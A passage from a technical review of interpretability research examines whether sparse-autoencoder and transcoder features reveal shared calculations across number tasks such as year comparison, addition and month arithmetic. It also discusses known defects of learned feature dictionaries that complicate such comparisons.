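The two sets of reviews shared the most features, 207, for a Jaccard index of 0.112. The other five pairs had indices between 0.044 and 0.073. Two random lists of this size would share 64 features on average, for an index of about 0.032, so every pair exceeded this baseline. But if only half the dictionary were ever active on these prompts, random lists would share 128 features on average, and four of the six pairs shared fewer than that. Only the overlap between the two sets of reviews, which involve the same kind of task, is clearly large.

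A feature can also be on two lists with opposite signs. If signs were random, all k signs of a feature on k lists would agree with probability $2 \times (1/2)^k$, so the expected share with mixed signs is

$$1 - 2^{1-k}$$

Each list has equal numbers of positive and negative features, so this is a reasonable baseline.

| Datasets with the feature | Number of features | Mixed signs | Expected with random signs |
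|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 497 | 44.1% | 50% |
| Three | 64 | 60.9% | 75% |
| Four | 4 | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The percentage of mixed signs rises with the number of datasets, but random signs would produce the same pattern, so the rise is not evidence that the most widely shared features are the least consistent. The signs agree somewhat more often than they would by chance. For features on two or three lists, the difference is probably too large to be luck, but four features are too few to support any conclusion.

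The agreement is still weak. Only 56% of the features on exactly two lists had the same sign on both. A "shared" feature is therefore mostly one that was related to usefulness in both datasets, and it may not have had the same role in each. Some features may have opposite roles, while others may have the wrong sign because 64 queries gave a noisy estimate. Repeating the selection on new queries from the same dataset would help separate these explanations. The scores are also correlations, so even a consistent sign wouldn't show that a feature affects the answer.

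Despite the mixed signs, features selected on one dataset helped to choose examples for another. With four examples per prompt, average accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 77.3% for features selected on the same dataset. But the selection tool in *PULSE* does not use the signs, and it also uses ordinary similarity across all the SAE features. Without the ordinary similarity, the selected features gave an accuracy of 73.5%, and random features gave 72.1%. Features can therefore transfer well between datasets in this test without having the same role in both.

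## Do number tasks share a calculation that features can trace?

Lan and colleagues found that when GPT-2 Small continues a list of numerals, number words or months, most of the step to the next item happens in one MLP block. Features on either side of such a block can show what information goes in and what comes out. But to establish that two tasks share a calculation, a researcher also has to know how the block computes its output from its input. The main test cases for this have been choosing a later year and adding two numbers.

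### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small

After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) scored GPT-2 Small on such prompts by its probability difference. If the start year ends in YY and the model gives the two-digit number y a probability of $p_y$, this is

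$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

A model that puts 85% on later years and 5% on the others scores 80%. GPT-2 Small scored 81.7% on average.

The researchers corrupted inputs by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. They then used path patching to find a circuit with two parts. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and carry it to the last token, where MLP blocks 8 to 11 do the comparison. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and block 11 does so for roughly the first 50 of them. Block 8 affects the output mostly through the other three blocks. The score was still 72.7% when everything outside the circuit received corrupted input, but it fell to −36.6% when only the circuit received corrupted input.

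Only a few of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 matter much, and none of them makes the comparison alone. Each neuron promotes a fixed pattern of years, and the start year only changes how strongly. A neuron that promotes every year after 40 helps when a war began in 1739, but it also wrongly promotes 45 for a war that began in 1760. The sum of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of greater-than.

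The circuit also works on related prompts. With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences in which something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on prompts with a price range. It recovered only 67.8% on lists of increasing years, but adding one MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

Better evidence of reuse comes from prompts on which the circuit gives wrong answers. If a war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the next number should be below 32, but GPT-2 Small predicts a larger one. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to do so. A separate mechanism for these prompts would be unlikely to make the same error. However, the prompts all have a similar format, which may be what activates the circuit. The circuit could solve "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model relies on other heads and blocks for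 this prompt and repeats 32.

The circuit could also be a lookup table, in which heads pass on the start year and MLP blocks have memorised which years come later. Hanna and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for the years lie in numerical order, which is consistent with the model actually comparing years. But removing the directions that contain this order hardly changed the answers.

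### From activations to computations

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain why SAE features don't solve the problem. An SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. A gradient can score the connection between a feature z before the block and a feature z′ after it:

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z \cdot \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

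The slope $\partial y / \partial z$, where y is the block's output, changes with the input. Suppose the connection runs through one neuron, ReLU(z − b), where b depends on other features. The slope is 1 when z exceeds b and 0 when it doesn't. So a "Polish surname" feature that activates a later feature on one prompt might have no effect on the next, and we can't tell from the score whether English surnames would have worked as well.

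A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block with a wider, sparser one. It has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE, but it receives the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output. If z contains the feature activations and TC(x) is the prediction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Each feature now has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

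$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \cdot \underbrace{\bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\bigr)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

If the fixed part is 0.5, feature i contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. The researcher can read the fixed part from the weights without running a prompt. For a connection through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's output-value matrix and its attention weight, which the method takes as given.

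The split is exact for the transcoder, but the transcoder only approximates the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the split's usefulness depends on how good the approximation is. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity in three models, though they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

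They also tested whether they could identify a feature from its connections, without seeing any text on which it was active. They traced one GPT-2 Small feature backwards to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. From these they guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the text on which it was active confirmed this.

For the greater-than task, they trained a transcoder on block 10. Its most relevant features activate for start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. Most of their input comes from features for two-digit numbers, through head 9.1. This head is also in all three of the sequence circuits that Lan and colleagues found, although it may carry different information in them. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons. The 24th feature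 promoted all years equally and made the results much worse until the researchers removed it. Even the full transcoder did not match the original block, and it covered only one of the four blocks.

### Building an attribution graph

To trace a calculation through all the blocks, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

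$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′. Training minimises the total error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

The researchers then build a graph for one prompt:

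1. Replace every MLP block with the transcoder's predictions. In an 18-layer research model, this replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on half of the test prompts.
2. Add an error term at each layer and token to make up the difference from the original, and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling at their original values.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output.
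4. Draw an edge from node s to node t with the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths between the two.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After the second step, the output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms correct any difference, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. Freezing makes each feature's input a plain sum of its incoming edges but, as in direct feature attribution, leaves the attention patterns unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at any error node that matters.

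Pruning needs a measure of influence that includes indirect paths. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If an output gets 0.75 of its input from feature P and 0.25 from feature Q, and Q gets 0.6 of its input from P, then P's total influence, direct and through Q, is 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.90. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* set its own limits, keeping the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. For the open Qwen-3 models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considered at most 7,500 features per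 graph, and each graph took between a few seconds and two minutes.

A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a group of features to the negative of their normal activation and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. Overall patterns of change in the replacement and original models agreed well one layer after an intervention (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but agreed less with each further layer, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

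Cross-layer features also shorten the paths. In one comparison, paths averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Shorter paths make graphs easier to read but can hide real steps. For a prompt about capitals, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not.

### Greater-than from a single prompt

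The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on the known circuit in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and built one graph, for a prompt about a war that lasted "from the year 1711 to 17". They took the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers, then varied the start year to see which years each feature promoted.

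Features related to the task turned up without any of the path patching that Hanna and colleagues had needed. But the calculation looked different:

- One highly ranked feature promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.
- Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes numbers from about 10 to 30.
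- A third is active only when the start year is 11.
- A parity feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task. In ordinary text, it is also active on "and" in "pros and cons".

No feature in this list is a general comparison, and the narrow ones look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons did. The choice of prompt probably explains part of this, since a search that starts from 1711 will favour features that matter for 11. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. In a joint review of such replications by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that training for sparsity probably causes the narrowness. The study also compared features only at the last token and did not intervene on them, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes to the answer.

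The neurons, the transcoder and the cross-layer transcoder give three descriptions of one calculation in one model. If two tasks each had a graph from only one prompt, the tasks could appear to use different features just because the prompts contained different numbers.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of addition. They built a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and also recorded each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These recordings show which sums each feature responds to.

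The graph has two main kinds of path, which run in parallel. In the first, which handles approximate size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which handles last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

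The researchers call the features for pairs "lookup table" features, and there is a mathematical reason for something like them to exist. Before its activation function, a feature's value is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Write g(x, y) for this value. Then

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5. It has to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model therefore can't get from the two numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step, and it needs features for narrower combinations in between.

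Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

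The fixed weights suggest that other addition problems share this structure. The weights across all features are hard to interpret because many connect features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect. When the researchers kept only features active on addition problems, most of the remaining connections made sense. They ran from features for single numbers, through the lookup features, to features for sums.

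### Sums that nobody asked for

The Anthropic researchers then looked for other text on which the feature for 6 and 9 was active. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely answer was 45. It was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the previous year, 1959, gives 1995. The graph for this citation included five kinds of feature also found in the graphs for plain sums, as well as features for the journal's founding date.

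When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They had identified these features on plain sums, but this prompt has no plus sign and doesn't contain the number 59, so a feature specific to the "calc:" format couldn't explain the result. Similar edits to months with the mod-10 features also succeeded, though those lists were explicitly ordered.

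The model can also use the result from the same features in a later step. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model treat the 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27.

This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses part of its addition mechanism, but it has clear gaps. The researchers found the examples by looking at text on which the feature was active, so they can't say how often the model adds numbers without it. They report the intervention for only one citation and give no success rate across many. The evidence also concerns the last-digit path more than the size path. Before any of these features can contribute, the model has to determine that addition is needed and find the two numbers, one of which may not be in the text. The researchers leave that step to future work.

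It's also uncertain whether the model contains a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoders don't seem to recover this shape, and they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. A smooth operation could therefore appear as many separate features for pairs of digits. If so, the swap from 1995 to 1998 would still show that both tasks use the operation, but the features would poorly describe how it works.

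### Addition in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so open models are important for checking these results. Arora and colleagues looked for the same kinds of feature among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found one neuron that tracks the last digit of the sum and another that tracks the tens digit, and both contribute to the output. The pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore not just a product of cross-layer transcoders.

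*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tests sharing more directly by comparing plain addition in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and hours, which start again after 12, 7 or 24 steps. In layer 18's MLP block, 28 neurons passed the study's threshold for addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the months and weekdays neurons, and all but one of the hours neurons, were among the 28 addition neurons. Random sets this small, from a layer with thousands of neurons, would hardly overlap.

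When the researchers set all but the 28 neurons in the block to zero, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%, and most of the new errors involved larger numbers. The 28 neurons also mattered for the other tasks, even when the researchers rephrased the questions. The researchers conclude that Llama adds in base 10 even when it reasons about cycles. They chose the threshold by eye, so the exact counts are somewhat arbitrary, but a different threshold is unlikely to remove such a complete overlap. This is probably the clearest case of several number tasks sharing a calculation, and the researchers found it by studying neurons instead of learned features.

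Learned features may add little beyond single neurons at this point in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined the same block with several transcoders and found that most of the features relevant to addition were close copies of single neurons. The table shows how ablating neurons or LlamaScope features changed accuracy on addition. LlamaScope is a published set of transcoders.

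| Ablated units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| All addition neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 addition features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The researchers conclude that the 24 features are artifacts of incomplete training. This would mean that more than a quarter of the features that seem to represent addition do nothing. But then ablating them along with the other 63 shouldn't have lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. Unless the two ablations differed in strength, the 24 features may act as a backup that matters only when the others are missing, like the backup heads in the name circuit.

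## Are learned features reliable units for comparing tasks?

Whether two tasks share a feature can depend on the dictionary used, because two dictionaries trained on the same model may divide the same information differently. Several known defects of SAEs produce this effect. Some mostly hide sharing, while others can also make tasks look more alike than they are.

### One weekday feature or ten

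Larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In a set of GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, the smallest SAE has a single weekday feature, which is active on all seven days. The largest has ten weekday features, of which three are active on every day and seven are each active on only one day.

Suppose the prompts for one task mention only Mondays and those for another mention only Fridays. In the smallest SAE, both tasks activate the same weekday feature, so their Jaccard index is 1. In the largest, each task activates the three general features and one of its own, so they share three of five features and the index is 0.6. If the general features have little effect on the answers, a causal threshold may remove them, which would lower the index to 0.

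The measured overlap between two tasks may be too high if a dictionary has one feature for all weekdays, because a researcher can't see whether the tasks depend on the particular day, and too low if it has seven separate features. Features also split more finely for some concepts than for others. Only the largest GPT-2 dictionaries have more than a few features for single calendar years, and most year features cover a range of years or a pattern such as the start and end of decades. Two tasks about different years could therefore seem to share more than two tasks about different weekdays, even if GPT-2 processed both pairs the same way.

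### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries by moving features between them, which they call stitching. They added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the smaller SAE had lacked that information. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had the information and the combined one now counted it twice. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they treated feature i of the larger SAE as new if its direction was not close to any direction in the smaller one:

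$$\max_j\ \cos\bigl(f_i^{\text{large}},\, f_j^{\text{small}}\bigr) < \theta$$

For GPT-2 Small, they set θ to 0.7, and 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. When one of these 657, a feature for the phrase "make sure", was active, reconstruction error was 22% higher than elsewhere for the smaller SAE and 13% higher for the larger one. Something that two tasks share can therefore be left in a small SAE's reconstruction error and be missing from its features.

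The remaining features mostly repeat information from the smaller SAE, but some seem to combine several of its features. Leask and colleagues explain why using the example of coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement. If one task involves blue squares and another involves blue circles, both tasks use the small SAE's "blue" feature, but they share no feature in the larger SAE.

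To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilds each of 49,152 features from about four of 2,304 broader ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

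Two tasks with no features in common may therefore still have parts in common. But the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and some would be poor evidence that two tasks share anything important. For example, features for Einstein and Egypt might share a part just because both words start with E.

### When a general feature falls silent

Splitting can also leave gaps in where the general feature activates. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how this happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". The specific feature absorbs part of the general feature's direction, and the general feature is no longer active when the specific one is.

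The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $f_0$ be the general direction and $f_1$ the specific one, at right angles and each of length 1, and suppose that both are present with strength 1:

$$x = f_0 + f_1 = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{f_0 + f_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With one feature for each direction, the activations add up to 2. A single feature that points along the combined direction rebuilds x just as well with an activation of 1.41. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained an SAE on data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the SAE learned a combined direction for the specific feature, and the general feature did not activate when the specific one was present.

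They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which has a feature of its own. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the main feature's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating this feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other.

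Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for items in an ordered list and a specific one for months in a list. Absorption could stop the general feature from activating on months but not on numerals, and the two tasks would then seem to have nothing in common. Ablation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because zeroing the general feature would damage the numerals task but not the months task, where the feature is already at zero. The result would look like good evidence of a mechanism specific to numerals.

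Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity could reduce absorption but did not eliminate it. Sparsity also affected the kind of error. In SAEs with few active features per token, the first-letter features were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, which would hide sharing between tasks. In SAEs with many active features per token, they missed fewer of the right words but were active on more of the wrong ones, which could create overlap between tasks that don't both involve the concept.

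### How often a feature misses relevant text

Absorption is one reason a feature may be inactive on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such misses are, whatever the cause. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activate it and had a language model write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

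In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Even features with clear labels sometimes had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in one of the largest SAEs, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of real examples, so poorly matched passages do not explain the failures.

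Misses like these matter when a feature has to pass a threshold. Hoang and colleagues counted a feature for a task only if it was active in at least 90% of the prompts. A feature active in 93% of the prompts for one task and 87% for another would count only for the first.

The averages cover mainly common and simple features. Tian and colleagues left out features too rare to supply 15 passages and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These two criteria excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, so the sensitivity of most features in the largest dictionaries is unknown.

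### Days and months on a circle

An SAE assigns one direction to each feature, but some information may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases by grouping SAE features with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the groups for weekdays and months each formed a circle, with the days or months in their usual order.

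By their definition, a plane counts as one two-dimensional feature only if no rotation splits it into two coordinates that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. A circle passes this test. Its two coordinates depend on each other, because each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions.

They then tested whether models use the circles. The prompts asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B did slightly better on months. For weekdays, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle:

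$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \bigl(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\bigr)$$

Here α is the number of the day. They replaced this point with the one for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the starting day that the model needs for the task. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have them without being able to use them for this task.

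Comparing lists of single features can miss a circle that two tasks share. Neighbouring days of the week are about 51 degrees apart on the circle, so a feature that points towards Monday has a projection of 0.62 on Tuesday and −0.22 on Wednesday, and a ReLU sets the negative value to zero. Two tasks could therefore use the same circle in the same way but activate different features because one set of prompts is about Mondays and the other about Wednesdays.

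The whole group of features does better. When Engels and colleagues repeated the Mistral test in the plane spanned by the SAE's weekday features, the replacement put the new answer ahead of the original by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the probe they had trained directly. When they applied both to activations two layers earlier, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe no longer worked. The dictionary had preserved the circle, but a researcher would have to compare groups of features to find it.

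Finding a circle for days and another for months also doesn't show that the two share a feature. The researchers trained a separate probe for each, so the results don't establish whether the circles lie in the same plane. The mod-10 features from *Successor Heads* could shift months but not days, which suggests that days and months differ in at least part of their encoding. It is also unclear how many features have this form, since the researchers found few other interpretable examples.

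### The same model, a different dictionary

Even with the same model, training data and dictionary size, SAEs don't all learn the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. If a researcher compares two tasks using a different SAE for each, some of the apparent difference between the tasks will come from the SAEs.

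Ghosh and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects this. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their features one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately. A feature has a consistent counterpart if both matchings choose the same reference feature, and it passes the strict test if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of tokens instead of to each one.)

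| SAE | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Passes strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 to 50 million tokens, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its individual features are reproducible. A consistent counterpart is also a weak match. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responds to words about medicine and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

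Agreement between different seeds may be lower than these figures. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs had the same starting values.

More data helps only if there is a single best dictionary. The researchers prove that two runs approach the same features if they have the same objective, their samples come to represent the same data, training approaches the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The last condition, called identifiability, is doubtful for real models. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300. Each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would pass the strict test even though both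 dictionaries describe the same plane.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that the features that change between seeds cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds, and that these features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. If this holds generally, two tasks may reliably share a subspace even when the individual features in it depend on the training seed.

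### Features just below the cutoff

Connections between features also look different from one seed to the next. Li trained TopK SAEs with six seeds for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and tried to translate one seed's attribution graph into another seed's features. A score of 1 means the translation reproduces every connection exactly. The score was 0.22 when each feature could match at most one feature in the other SAE, and 0.57 when it could match a combination of several. Only 20% of the decoder directions needed just one counterpart, so counting one-to-one matches misses much of what the SAEs have in common.

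The score was higher, at 0.85, for the part of the graph involving features active in the first SAE, but it fell to 0.47 when Li also kept only the active features of the second SAE. Most of the loss came from features ranked just below the top K. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while a random 10% recovered 11%.

A cutoff can also make two tasks look different within a single SAE. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 features per token, so a feature that ranks 15th on a numeral and 18th on a month is active in only one of the tasks, even if its score is nearly the same in both. In the public SAEs that Li tested, reducing one feature in the previous layer by only 10% changed which features the next SAE selected in 19 to 25% of cases.

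These borderline features may affect the model's output less than they affect the comparison. In Li's test on subject-verb agreement, the features that entered the selection after an ablation accounted for only 8% of the ablation's effect on the output. Comparing feature scores before the cutoff is applied would remove much of the problem, which is smaller in ReLU SAEs.

### Features that a researcher defines

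One way to judge an SAE is to compare it with features built from known properties of a task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the name task in GPT-2 Small. They described each prompt by three properties: the receiver's name (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated a head's output a on prompt p as

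$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}}(p) + u_{\text{S}}(p) + u_{\text{Pos}}(p)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all prompts. The vector for a receiver called Mary, for instance, is the average over prompts with that receiver, minus $\bar{a}$. To change the receiver from John to Mary, the researchers subtract John's vector and add Mary's. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does after patching in the real activation from a prompt with Mary.

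The researchers made comparable edits with the SAEs by removing one feature and adding another. Standard ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised vectors. TopK SAEs were competitive, as were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. They did best when the researchers could choose the most effective features for each edit, regardless of how those features were labeled.

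An edit can succeed even if the SAE hasn't separated the three properties. If an SAE had one feature for every combination of names and order, similar to the "blue square" feature, swapping a single feature could make each edit, but the swap would overwrite all three properties. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

The successful SAEs were trained only on activations from the name task. Standard SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task. However, using a separate SAE for each task would bring back the differences between dictionaries. A single SAE trained on both tasks would avoid that, but the researchers didn't test one. Supervised vectors don't require training an SAE. Researchers must name the relevant properties in advance, though, so they can use these vectors to test a suspected similarity but not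 to find an unexpected one.

MLP neurons are another alternative. They are part of the model, so they don't change with an SAE's seed, width or training data. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits can be about as small as feature circuits. The main risk is false sharing, since one neuron may respond to unrelated things in two tasks. The 28 addition neurons that Llama-3.1-8B reuses for months, weekdays and hours are better evidence of real sharing because removing everything else in their block did little harm to addition.

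### Comparing tasks within one dictionary

Researchers can reply that they don't need a perfect dictionary to compare tasks. If they use the same SAE for both tasks, a difference between seeds can't explain a difference between the tasks. This reply works well for positive results. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped a digit-pair feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the predicted year of a citation changed, and that effect was real even if another dictionary would have split the feature in two.

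Finding no shared feature in a single SAE is weak evidence that two tasks use different mechanisms, because the SAE's dictionary can treat the tasks differently even when the model does not. The dictionary may have one general feature for years but separate features for individual weekdays, or absorption may stop a feature from firing on months but not on numerals.

Another reply is to repeat the comparison with other dictionaries, since a shared feature that appears across seeds and widths is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that a feature is reproducible before making claims about it. Some studies have done this. *Successor Heads* averaged its features over 100 training runs, and Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural features in Pythia-70M with newly trained SAEs.

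Training more dictionaries can't remove an error that they all share, though. Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty, so the same general feature might fail to activate on the same task in every run. A linear probe can help to detect this. In Chanin and colleagues' example, a probe for "starts with S" recognised "short" even though the SAE's main feature for it didn't activate. A researcher who suspects that numerals and months share a code for position can train a probe on numerals, then edit the model's activations on the months task along the probe's direction. If the answers change as predicted, the tasks share a usable direction, even if no SAE has a single feature for it.

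## What does a feature-level account leave unexplained?

If two tasks share features that affect the answers in both and reappear in several dictionaries, a researcher knows what information the tasks have in common, but not what the model does with it. A mechanistic explanation also has to cover how the model computes each feature from earlier ones, under what conditions it does so, and what it will do on untested inputs.

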